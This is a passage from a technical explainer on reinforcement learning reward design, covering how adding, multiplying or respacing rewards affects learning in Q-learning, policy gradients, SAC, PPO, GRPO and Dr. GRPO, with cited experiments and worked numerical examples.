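The same shift of 1 was harmful in one task and best in the other. At γ = 0.99, it lowers the non-terminal potentials by 100, which adds about 100 to the reward for ending an episode. In Cart Pole an episode usually ends in failure, while in Mountain Car it can end in success. The extra reward only replaces bonuses the agent would otherwise collect later, and accurate value estimates would reflect this. An agent whose estimates start near zero gets the extra reward at once but has to learn about the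 later bonuses step by step.

A potential can also give misleading signals without any shift. Müller and Kudenko show that if the potential is positive, a step that raises it by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, the shaping reward at first discourages any step that raises the potential by less than about 0.5. They therefore used potentials that grow exponentially, so that small steps near the goal change the potential more.

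In larger systems, other parts of the training pipeline can interfere with the guarantees for shaping. According to Bahrpeyma, these guarantees need checking when training uses replay buffers (stores of past transitions that the agent reuses), value networks trained on their own predictions, or reward normalisation. For example, if an algorithm divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, the size of the shaping rewards changes during training even if the potential is fixed.

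### When the constant dominates the values

Even without an added constant, most tasks have an average reward that differs from zero, and this average can make up nearly all of a state's value. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, split the value of a state under a policy π into three parts:

V(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + relative value of s + error

Here r(π) is the policy's average reward per step, and the error goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The agent needs only the relative values to choose between actions, but it must also learn the offset r(π)/(1 − γ).

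"Reward Centering" gives the example of a cycle of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the values of A, B and C are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At γ = 0.99 they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so they differ by only about 1 or 2 but share an offset of 100. An estimation error of 2% would be enough to hide those differences. Adding c to every reward raises the offset by a further c/(1 − γ).

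Reward centering removes the offset by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward before the agent updates its values. The agent adjusts this estimate as it learns. A running average of the rewards works when the agent learns about the policy it is following. In Q-learning, the agent learns about the greedy policy while following an exploratory one, so Naik and colleagues instead update the estimate with the temporal-difference error, the bracketed term in the Q-learning update.

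The test used a queuing task in which jobs with rewards of 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrive one at a time, and the agent accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. Rejecting a job gives no reward, but accepting a low-reward job may occupy a server needed for a higher-reward one. The agent kept its value estimates in a table, started them at zero, and explored with ε = 0.1 for 80,000 steps. Each setting had 50 runs.

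Naik and colleagues then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The best policy is the same in all five versions, but Q-learning without centering learned at substantially different rates. With centering, the five learning curves were nearly the same.

The average learned value for states visited late in training on the original rewards shows how much of the value estimates came from the offset.

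| Discount | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values without centering | 4.78 | 12.95 | 26.57 | 267.91 | 1434.47 |
| Values with centering | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Between discounts of 0.9 and 0.99, the values without centering grew tenfold, as 1/(1 − γ) does. Another tenfold increase would have taken them to about 2,700 at 0.999, but they reached only 1,434. The estimates were probably still rising when training stopped. While they rise, the estimates for states the agent visits often have risen further than the rest, so an action can look better just because it leads to one of those states.

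A table can represent any set of values, so approximation error cannot explain the differences between the five versions. The convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning also holds with or without the constant. Naik and colleagues therefore see the problem as one of learning speed rather than convergence.

Similar effects appeared with function approximation. In Catch, the agent moves a crate to catch falling fruit, earning 1 for each catch and −1 for each miss. With a linear approximation and the original rewards, Q-learning without centering did well even at high discount factors. Subtracting 2 from every reward made its performance vary significantly with the discount factor, and centering removed this effect. DQN, which took the whole pixel grid as input, was also sensitive to added constants between −4 and 4 when run without centering. Centering made it learn at about the same rate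 for all of them.

### Constants in larger continuing tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested larger constants on harder problems. They trained simulated robots with PPO and with DDPG, TD3 and SAC, three algorithms that learn a policy and Q-values together. In one group of tasks, a robot that falls or flips over receives a penalty and returns to a starting position. The task then continues and later rewards still count, so adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

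The next table shows the effect of adding 100 to every reward. Each cell gives the change in final performance without centering, then with centering. Performance is the average reward over the last 10,000 of 3 million steps, after removing the added constant. A change of −100% means that the final policy did no better than a random one.

| Robot | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −93%, +2% | −96%, +4% | −55%, 0% | −70%, +4% |
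| Ant | −137%, −3% | −126%, +5% | −85%, −2% | −63%, +1% |
| Hopper | −54%, −1% | −70%, −3% | −21%, 0% | −28%, +1% |
| Humanoid | −106%, −3% | −132%, −8% | −114%, −3% | −46%, −2% |
| Walker2d | −50%, −5% | −69%, +5% | −44%, −5% | −44%, +3% |

Subtracting 100 from every reward without centering also reduced final performance in all 20 of these combinations, by 29% to 104%. With centering, performance changed by at most 7%. These constants are large, since the robots earn only about 4 to 13 per step on the original rewards. At γ = 0.99, a constant of 100 adds 10,000 to every value.

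The agents differed in their final policies as well as in how fast they learned. The shifted agents might have caught up with more than three million steps of training, but a developer who stopped there would have a robot that walks badly, or not at all, because of a constant that does not change which policy is best.

Centering also helped on the original rewards, where the offset comes from the robot's average reward. Wan and colleagues report average improvements over 15 robot tasks of 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. On six Atari games, the average improvements were 11% for DQN, 22% for SAC and 19% for PPO. These figures compare all the reward collected during training, so they don't separate faster learning from better final policies.

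The average gain for SAC is misleading about a typical task because it comes almost entirely from one swimming robot, for which centering raised performance by 2,273%. Without that robot the average is about 7%, and the median over all 15 tasks is 3%. None of the algorithms learned to swim reasonably well in most runs, and a percentage gain can be very large when the starting performance is barely better than random.

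A policy gradient depends on the reward only through advantages. PPO is still sensitive to constants because it estimates advantages with a value network, which has to learn the offset. Wan and colleagues' version also normalised the advantages in each batch, which usually includes subtracting their mean. That would remove an error shared by all states, so the damage presumably came from errors that differed between states.

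### A single sample can point the wrong way

REINFORCE has no initial value estimates, but adding a constant to the reward still affects its individual updates. Suppose a softmax policy chooses with equal probability between two arms that pay 1 and 0, and the learning rate η is 1. When the agent samples an arm, that arm's score rises by half the reward and the other arm's score falls by the same amount. The table shows the change in the better arm's score after one sample.

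| Constant added | Rewards | Better arm sampled | Worse arm sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 and −2 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 and 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| +1 | 2 and 1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

The average update is the same in every row, but sampling the worse arm lowers that arm's probability when the constant is −0.5 and raises it from 50% to 73% when the constant is +1. Subtracting a baseline b has the same effect as adding a constant of −b, so a baseline of 0.5 also produces the second row.

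Baselines affect more than the amount of noise in the updates, though they are usually used to reduce it. In the first and last rows, the better arm's score changes by +1 or −0.5 with equal probability, so the first update has the same mean and variance in both. The rows differ in which sample causes which change. With a constant of +1, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the choice it just made, while with a constant of −2 it becomes more likely to try the other arm.

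This difference grows over repeated updates. With rewards of 1 and 0, the chance that the agent picks the worse arm in all of its first ten steps is 0.1%. With rewards of 2 and 1, it is about 17% for the first ten steps and still about 2% for the first 1,000, because each choice of the worse arm makes the next one more likely. Ordinary REINFORCE still samples the better arm eventually, since its updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain.

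A natural policy gradient does not slow down in this way, so it can settle permanently on the worse arm. Its sampled version raises the chosen arm's score by the reward divided by that arm's probability, so each arm's score rises by its reward on average. From even odds with rewards of 2 and 1, the agent has about a 41% chance of picking the worse arm at every step. With rewards of 1 and 0, this probability is zero, because choosing the worse arm changes nothing and choosing the better arm makes that arm more likely. The exact natural gradient gives the same path in both cases, so the permanent difference comes entirely from sampling.

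Potential shaping acts on REINFORCE in the same way. In a complete episode with zero potential at the end, the shaped return from step k is Gₖ − Φ(sₖ), so shaping is the same as subtracting a baseline of Φ(sₖ). If the potentials are the optimal values, the returns of 0.81 and 0.8 from the top cell of the two-exit corridor become 0 and −0.01. A potential that gives Q-learning good starting estimates therefore also gives REINFORCE a good baseline.

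According to Naik and colleagues, a baseline makes policy updates less noisy, while centering makes the baseline easier to learn because the value network no longer has to estimate the offset. In preliminary tests of PPO on six continuing robot tasks, centering slightly improved performance on all of them.

### Learning from another policy's answers

So far the average policy-gradient update has not depended on the constant. This is true only if the samples come from the policy that the agent is updating. Language-model training often reuses answers that an earlier version of the model wrote, since generating new ones takes time. Suppose a policy μ wrote the answers, and REINFORCE applies its usual update to the current policy π without correcting for the difference. If every answer has its own score, the average change in the score of answer a is proportional to

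μ(a) r(a) − π(a) × (average reward under μ)

Adding c to every reward adds c[μ(a) − π(a)] to this expression. The extra term is zero when the two policies are the same. Otherwise, a positive c moves the current policy towards the older one, and a negative c moves it away.

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, half of the stored answers are right, and the policy gives the right answer with probability π. With rewards of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the update raises the right answer's score until π approaches 1. With rewards of 2 and 1, the change in that score is proportional to 1 − 1.5π, so training stops when π reaches two thirds. A model that already gives the right answer 90% of the time would get worse. With rewards of −1 and −2, the change is proportional to −0.5 + 1.5π, so π approaches 1 if it starts above one third and 0 if it starts below.

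The right answer is best under all three pairs of rewards. More training, smaller steps or larger samples would not make the three policies the same, because the average update stops at a different policy for each pair.

Two corrections remove the effect. The first weights each sample by π(a)/μ(a), which makes the average update the same as if the current policy had generated the answers. PPO and GRPO use such weights but clip them, so the correction is incomplete once the policies differ greatly. The second subtracts the mean reward of the stored answers, as GRPO does within each group. All three pairs of rewards then become 0.5 and −0.5, so the right answer's score rises at the same rate in each case.

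## Multiplying the reward by a constant

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c never changes the best policy, but the models of imperfect agents disagree about what else it does. A c above 1 sharpens a Boltzmann policy, while gradient flow without a penalty only follows the same path c times faster. With an entropy bonus or KL penalty of fixed weight, the policy that training aims for also moves, because

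c × expected reward − λ KL = c × [ expected reward − (λ/c) KL ]

Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and λ is 1. The KL-regularised optimum is correct 23% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises this to 99.96%, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 11%.

Longer training can show whether scaling the reward changes only how fast the agent learns or also which policy it learns. If only the speed changes, an agent with rewards a tenth as large reaches the same policy after ten times as many steps. Otherwise, it doesn't reach that policy however long it trains.

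### Step size and Adam

In plain gradient ascent, multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as multiplying the step size by c. If we multiply every reward in the two-exit corridor by 81, the gap in the top cell grows to 0.81, and after a hundred average REINFORCE steps the policy goes down with probability 0.99 instead of 0.62.

Scaling the reward causes more trouble when the updates are sampled. The returns from the top cell are now 65.6 and 64.8, so without a baseline the first sample raises the chosen action's score by about 32. From then on the agent takes that action almost every time, even if it is the wrong one. The agent learns faster along the same path, as predicted, only while the steps stay small.

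Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c doesn't change the behavior of tabular Q-learning that starts from zero and explores ε-greedily. Every entry in the table is c times as large at every step, so the greedy actions are the same. With other starting estimates, scaling the reward changes how optimistic those estimates are.

Neural networks usually learn with Adam, an optimiser that sets each parameter's step to

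η m / (√v + δ)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and δ is a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the whole loss by c multiplies both m and √v by c, so the step hardly changes. The exception is when gradients are so small that δ matters. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ the step is 99% of η, but with a gradient a thousandth of that size it is only 9%.

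Adam therefore nearly removes the effect of scaling on learning speed when the constant multiplies the whole loss, but often the constant multiplies only part of the loss. Entropy and KL terms with fixed weights do not grow with the reward, so scaling still changes the balance between them and the reward. A value network's loss is a squared error, so it grows as c². If the policy and the value estimate share parameters, both parts of the loss affect the same updates. The table covers the case where their gradients on a shared parameter are equal at c = 1.

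| c | Policy gradient | Value gradient | Policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

When the policy and value function share a network, larger rewards can slow the policy's learning because Adam keeps the total step about the same size. Under gradient flow, larger rewards would speed it up. Normalising the advantages makes the imbalance between the policy and value gradients worse at large c, because the policy gradient stays at 1 while the value gradient still grows to 100. Separate networks avoid this competition, but the value network must still reach outputs c times as large with steps of the same size.

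### Early evidence from simulated robots

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, the algorithm used in the robot experiments above, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Its equations omit the weight of the bonus, because dividing the reward by that weight has the same effect. The scale of the reward mattered a great deal, even though they used Adam and separate networks for policy and values.

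On Ant, a four-legged robot, small rewards produced a nearly uniform policy that failed to exploit the reward. With large rewards, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy became almost deterministic and settled in a poor local optimum. Haarnoja and colleagues found that reward scale was the only setting they needed to tune. They multiplied the rewards by 5 for four of the robots, and by 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid.

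The Boltzmann model explains the nearly uniform policy but not why large rewards hurt performance, since a sharper Boltzmann policy should earn more. An agent that loses its randomness early stops collecting the experience it needs to find a better policy, so scaling affected both the policy the agent was trained towards and how it learned.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) rescaled the rewards of DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy and has no entropy bonus, so scaling doesn't change which policy is best. They tested the HalfCheetah and Hopper robots with five random seeds per setting. Very small factors badly hurt performance on both robots, and on HalfCheetah the agent failed to learn with factors below 0.01. Factors of 1 or 10 often worked well, but the results differed between robots and changed when the networks used layer normalisation,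 which standardises the activations within a layer. Henderson and colleagues took this as a sign that the effect comes from deep networks and gradient-based training.

The finer comparisons deserve little weight. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found much higher returns on HalfCheetah with no rescaling than with a factor of 0.1, which two earlier works had reported as the best. Henderson and colleagues also ran another algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got significantly different learning curves. A complete failure to learn is harder to attribute to chance, but runs of fixed length cannot show whether an agent with tiny rewards is unable to learn or just learning slowly.

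### Putting rewards on a common scale

Later methods are designed to make one set of hyperparameters work at any reward scale. For SAC, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) adjusts the entropy weight during training so that the policy's average entropy meets a target. *SACn* (2025) describes this as maximising reward subject to a lower bound on entropy. Multiplying the rewards by c does not change which policy solves that problem, and the entropy weight ends up c times as large. The agent may still behave differently while the weight is adjusting.

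Training on Atari games requires some way to handle differences in reward scale, because the games' highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in VideoPinball. The traditional method is reward clipping, which limits each reward to between -1 and 1. If all nonzero rewards are whole numbers, multiplying them by 10 before clipping has no effect. But clipping also makes a reward of 1 as good as a reward of 100, so it can change the best policy.

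Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, trained PPO on 57 Atari games with and without reward clipping. They added several techniques from DreamerV3, an agent designed to work across many kinds of task. The techniques made little difference when rewards were clipped, but recovered most of the performance lost when they were not.

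The symlog technique helped far more than the others when used alone. It trains the value network to predict sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1) instead of the return x, so a target of 1,000 becomes 6.9 and a target of a million becomes 13.8. Symlog does not change the policy's loss, and PPO already normalises advantages, so large scores probably hurt training mainly through the value network. However, the comparison does not test scaling alone, because removing the clip also restores the differences between large and small rewards within a game.

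Sullivan and colleagues added the techniques one at a time on 35 robot-control tasks whose returns already lay between 0 and 1,000, and the results were similar or slightly worse. An earlier method, Pop-Art, continually renormalises the value network's targets.

DreamerV3 also rescales the returns that train the policy. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) measure the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smooth it over time, and divide the returns by this range or by 1, whichever is larger. This let them use the same entropy weight, 0.0003, on more than 150 tasks. If the range grows from 50 to 500, the division cancels the change, but if it shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, the divisor stays at 1 and the reward counts for a tenth as much against the entropy bonus.

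Hafner and colleagues chose this lower limit because, when rewards are rare, their standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly amplifies returns of any size, including errors in the value estimates. They also considered a fixed entropy target, but say that it explores slowly when rewards are rare and leads to lower final performance when they are plentiful. DreamerV3's success does not by itself show that its rescaling rule is better, since the agent differs in many other ways from the agents it was compared with.

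### Group-normalised advantages

The scale of a learned reward model is largely arbitrary. Razin and colleagues note that multiplying its scores by c multiplies the reward variance by c². They normalised the reward models in their experiments so that a larger scale would not be mistaken for better separation between answers. GRPO similarly normalises rewards for each prompt.

Suppose we replace rewards of 0 and 1 with −1 and 1, so that each reward r becomes 2r − 1. The group's mean m becomes 2m − 1 and its standard deviation s becomes 2s, which gives

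[ (2r − 1) − (2m − 1) ] / 2s = (r − m) / s

With two correct answers out of eight, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 in both cases. Any positive factor and any added constant cancel in the same way, a property known as affine invariance.

The small constant in the denominator makes the invariance slightly inexact. A constant of 0.0001 reduces these advantages by only 0.02%, but if we first divide the rewards by 10,000, the advantages shrink to 30% of their original size.

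*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a perfect checker, dividing by the standard deviation also makes the probability of a wrong answer eventually fall as 1/t² instead of 1/t. Doubling both rewards then leaves this late error rate unchanged, whereas without the division it would halve the rate.

Since GRPO's KL penalty does not go through this division, its weight relative to the original reward is λ times the standard deviation, which differs from prompt to prompt. For rewards of 0 and 1 and λ = 1, large groups give these values:

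| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Effective KL weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The penalty restrains the policy one-fifth as much on a question it almost always gets wrong as on one it gets right half the time. It also weakens as the policy approaches 100% accuracy on a question.

Group normalisation changes the stopping point. In the opening example, the reference policy was correct 10% of the time and the optimum was 23%. With group normalisation, an exact KL penalty and a separate score for each answer, gradient flow stops at about 45%. Multiplying the rewards by 10 doesn't change that figure, but without normalisation it raises the optimum to 99.96%. If the penalty is instead included in the reward before normalisation, multiplying only the task reward changes its weight relative to the penalty, so the stopping point moves.

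### Removing the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that dividing by each question's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes this as a change of objective. With large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, the probability of a correct answer, because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Raising p from 1% to 4% on one question then counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 60% on another. Both objectives are highest when every answer is correct, but they lead to different trade-offs when improving on one question makes the model worse on another.

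Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), in which the advantage is just the reward minus the group mean. If two answers out of eight are correct, rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of 0.75 for correct answers and −0.25 for incorrect ones. Rewards of −1 and 1 double both advantages, so the reward scale matters again in principle. If training uses Adam and no KL penalty, Adam removes nearly all the difference. With a KL penalty of fixed weight, switching from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 has the same effect on the target as halving λ.

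Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length. That division makes GRPO penalize each token less in a longer wrong answer. With an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 for a 100-token answer and 0.00058 for a 1,000-token answer.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using competition mathematics questions, rewards of 0 and 1, and no KL penalty. Answers grew longer under both methods as rewards rose. GRPO's answers kept growing after reward gains slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter without hurting accuracy. These results fit the argument about length, but the experiment removed both divisions at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

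*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) separates the two changes in short, 80-step runs of a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. One variant changes only the length division, and Dr. GRPO also drops the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy with two random seeds, compared with 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO. It was the only variant to beat that run with both seeds, but its lead was no larger than the difference between seeds. It therefore remains unclear whether dropping the standard deviation improves accuracy.

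Another variant in the same experiment divides by the group's mean reward instead. This cancels a constant multiplier but not an added constant. If two of eight answers are correct, and rewards are 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, the mean is −0.5, so dividing by it would reverse the sign of every advantage.

### Which prediction holds where

The Boltzmann prediction describes the target of training when an entropy bonus or KL penalty has a fixed weight and nothing rescales the reward first. Gradient flow predicts that multiplying the reward by a constant changes how fast the policy moves along its training path, but not the path itself. This second prediction requires plain gradient steps and no entropy bonus or KL penalty.

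| Training setup | Effect of multiplying every reward by c |
|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning from zero, ε-greedy | None |
| Plain policy gradient, small steps, no penalty | Same path, c times faster |
| Adam, no penalty, no value network | Almost none |
| Adam, policy and value network share parameters | A larger c can slow the policy |
| Fixed entropy or KL weight, no normalisation | The target moves, even with Adam |
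| Entropy weight adjusted to meet a target | Same target, possibly a different path |
| DreamerV3's return scaling | None on the policy's loss while the range stays above 1 |
| GRPO, KL penalty outside the normalisation | Almost none |
| Dr. GRPO with a fixed KL weight | The target moves |

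## Changing the spacing between rewards

Replacing the corridor's goal-only reward with the two-exit reward changes the sizes of the action gaps relative to one another, whereas multiplying every reward by a constant does not. This kind of change should alter behaviour under Boltzmann choice, KL-regularised choice and gradient flow. Once an ε-greedy agent has learned Q\*, the sizes of the gaps don't affect its choices, but they do affect how long it takes to learn which action is best.

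Suppose a Q-learning agent with a step size of 0.1 already has correct estimates for the lower cells and the top exit, but its estimate for "down" in the top cell starts at zero. After n moves down from the top cell, that estimate is 0.81 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). It overtakes the estimate for "up" after 7 moves if the top exit is worth 0.4, after 19 if it is worth 0.7, and after 42 if it is worth 0.8. Each tenfold reduction in the gap between the top exit's value and 0.81 adds about 22 moves. Until the estimates cross, an agent with ε = 0.1 goes down on only one in twenty visits to the top cell, so 42 moves take about 840 visits.

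### Ten million random rewards

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, measured how much learning speed varies among rewards with the same best policy. They used a small gridworld from a standard AI textbook, in which the agent must reach a goal without entering a lava cell. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1. They generated about ten million reward functions by giving every cell a random reward between −1 and 1. About 5,000 of these, or 0.05%, made their target policy optimal.

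They then trained a Q-learning agent on each of these for 10,000 steps and counted the steps on which the agent's highest-valued action matched the target policy. An ideal optimiser would have had the same count on all 5,000, but the agents' counts differed significantly.

To explain the differences, Sowerby and colleagues introduce the subjective discount of a reward function. This is the lowest discount for which the target policy is optimal there and at every discount between it and the true one. In the two-exit corridor, walking down from the top cell is worth γ² and leaving at the top is worth 0.8, so the subjective discount is √0.8, or about 0.894. Under the goal-only reward, going down is best at any discount above zero. A low subjective discount means the agent can find the best action without looking far ahead. In the random sample, a low subjective discount was a reliable, though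 imperfect, sign of fast learning.

The subjective discount can be low even when action gaps are small. Potential shaping with the optimal values leaves every gap unchanged, but it gives the best action in each state the highest immediate reward, which lowers the subjective discount to zero. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) measures the same property through gaps over limited horizons, which count only the rewards from the next few steps. After shaping with the optimal values, the gap over every horizon equals the full action gap. Devidze's method looks for reward functions that keep these short-horizon gaps large while giving rewards in only a few states.

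The random sample does not isolate the effect of either property, because the 5,000 reward functions also differ in average reward, which determines how optimistic the agent's starting estimates are.

Sowerby and colleagues also construct rewards directly, with a linear program that maximises a margin δ under three sets of constraints:

- at the true discount, the target action in each state is worth at least δ more than any other action
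- the same holds at a lower discount that the designer chooses
- every reward lies between −1 and 1

The program is linear because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. Without the limits on the rewards, multiplying them all by a large enough constant could make δ arbitrarily large.

The textbook's rewards for the gridworld are −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. The linear program set them to −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action matched the target policy 88,364 times with the new rewards and 83,666 times with the old ones, so mismatches fell by 29%. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than the lowest. Lowering the subjective discount can shrink the action gap towards zero, so Sowerby and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.01.

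### Goal rewards and step penalties

A designer who wants an agent to reach a goal quickly can reward the goal or penalise every step before it. As Sowerby and colleagues recount, Koenig and Simmons (1993) compared the two for Q-learning in deterministic tasks, with all estimates starting at zero. They found that the time needed to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states under a goal reward, but under step penalties it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

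Sowerby and colleagues reproduced the difference in a chain of 60 states with a discount of 0.95. The agent starts at the left end and must reach the goal at the right end. They also tested the reward their linear program produced, which combines the goal reward and the penalty. The subjective discounts in the table require a gap of at least 0.01.

| Reward function | Goal | Other states | Action gap | Subjective discount |
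|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 | 0 | 0.0024 | None |
| Step penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| Combined | 1 | −1 | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

The agent learned much more slowly with the goal reward than with the other two, which performed similarly. This looks like strong evidence that larger action gaps speed up learning, but a short calculation suggests a different explanation. A state n steps from the goal is worth γⁿ under the goal reward. Under the step penalty, it is worth

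−(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) = 20γⁿ − 20

The step penalty is therefore the goal reward multiplied by 20, plus potential shaping with a potential of 20 in every state before the goal. All the gaps are 20 times as large as under the goal reward, so their proportions are unchanged.

Multiplying the reward does not change how an ε-greedy Q-learning agent behaves if its estimates start at zero. The shaping has the same effect as raising the starting estimates, by Wiewiora's equivalence. The agent with step penalties therefore behaves like an agent with the goal reward whose estimates all start at 1, which is at least as high as any value in the chain. So this comparison tests the effect of optimistic starting estimates, and changing only those estimates would give the same result.

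### Subgoals that slow learning down

The other experiments on the chain do change the spacing. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal in every third state and kept the rewards of 1 for the goal and −1 for ordinary states. They first gave all 19 subgoals a reward of −0.7, and the agent learned more slowly than it did without subgoal rewards.

The action gaps explain why. Stepping back and forth over a subgoal gives an average reward of −0.85 per step, while walking on gives −0.9, so only the distant goal makes it worthwhile to keep walking. If states 3, 6, 9 and so on are subgoals, the gap in state 3 is about 0.004, whereas the smallest gap without subgoal rewards is 0.051. The average reward per step along the way hardly changes, so a difference in optimism is a less likely explanation here.

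The linear program instead produced subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal. These lowered the subjective discount from about 0.95 to 0.82, and the agent learned significantly faster than with equal subgoal rewards. Sowerby and colleagues also gave every state its own reward. The program's rewards had a subjective discount of 0.21. Another set, selected to have an action gap near zero, performed much worse, so frequent rewards help only if they are spaced well.

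Computing such rewards requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, propose rules for setting rewards that require only a ranking of states into tiers, from worst to best. Rewards in the right order can still favor an inferior policy. In the textbook gridworld, they drew 1,000 random sets of rewards in which the lava was worst and the goal best. For 90.5% of the sets, the best policy under those rewards was inferior to some other policy. By every point in time, the other policy was at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit the lava, and at some point it did strictly better.

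One of their examples gives −1 for the lava, −0.9 per ordinary step and 0 for the goal. At a discount of 0.9, wandering forever costs 9, so falling into the lava is the cheaper of the two. Their rule for three tiers therefore compares the lava and the goal with the cost of wandering:

lava reward < ordinary reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward

### Widening every gap

Designers can also widen the gaps through the update rule. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) motivate this in *Increasing the Action Gap* by noting that the Q\*-value of a bad action assumes the agent takes it once and then acts perfectly. But if the action leaves the agent in the same state, an agent that misjudged the choice the first time will probably repeat the mistake.

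Bellemare and colleagues give the example of an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Cake gives a reward of 1, but half the time it leads to a permanent bad state. Eating once lowers the expected return by a small amount ε compared with abstaining. An agent that wrongly believes cake is better will keep eating until it ends up in the bad state, which lowers its expected return by ε/(1 − γ/2). At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the gap between the values of abstaining and eating is 0.01 under Q\*, and 0.018 if the value of eating accounts for the repetition. Their "consistent" update rule produces the larger gap.

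They then prove that many other update rules are safe. A rule preserves the optimal values and never narrows a gap if it lowers the usual new estimate for an action by no more than

α × [ max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

for some α below 1, and never raises it. The bracket is the current distance between that action's estimate and the highest one in the state. Advantage learning, a method from the 1990s, lowers each estimate by exactly this amount. When its estimates settle, the best action has its usual value and every gap is 1/(1 − α) times as large. With α = 0.9, the gap in the top cell of the two-exit corridor grows from 0.01 to 0.1.

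Ordinary Q-learning would learn the same values if the designer cut the reward for leaving at the top from 0.8 to 0.71 and lowered the rewards for the other two upward moves in the same proportion. Advantage learning is thus equivalent to a reward change that preserves the best policy and widens all the gaps without changing the value of any state. The designer would need to know Q\* to make this change in advance, whereas the update rule uses the agent's own estimates.

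A wider gap should help when estimates contain errors. If each estimate may be off by up to e, the greedy action is certain to be the best only if the gap exceeds 2e. Bellemare and colleagues tested this on 60 Atari games by changing only DQN's update rule. After 100 million frames per game, advantage learning scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 games and lower on one. In a longer test with the original DQN settings, the median improvement was 8.4% and the average 27.0%.

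The measured gaps grew in a sample episode of Space Invaders. But the estimated values also fell and became more realistic. DQN tends to overestimate values because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, and this bias is strongest when the estimates are close together. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that wider gaps reduce the bias, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the agents improved because they confused fewer actions or because they overestimated less. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) still assesses new update rules by whether they preserve the optimum and widen the gaps.

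### Gaps of very different sizes

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, challenge the idea that small gaps are the problem. They used a chain of 50 states in which going left is best at every discount, so lowering the discount changes the gaps but not the best policy. To remove the effects of exploration, they updated every action in every state on each pass. A table of values worked well at all discounts. When neighbouring states shared parameters, performance collapsed below a certain discount, and the more states shared each parameter, the higher that discount was. The shared parameters could have represented the correct values exactly, so the failure came from learning.

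Two further tests suggest that the small gaps produced by low discounts do not cause the failure. Multiplying the rewards by 100 made every gap 100 times as large but did not significantly change performance. Neither did adding 100 to all the values, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values.

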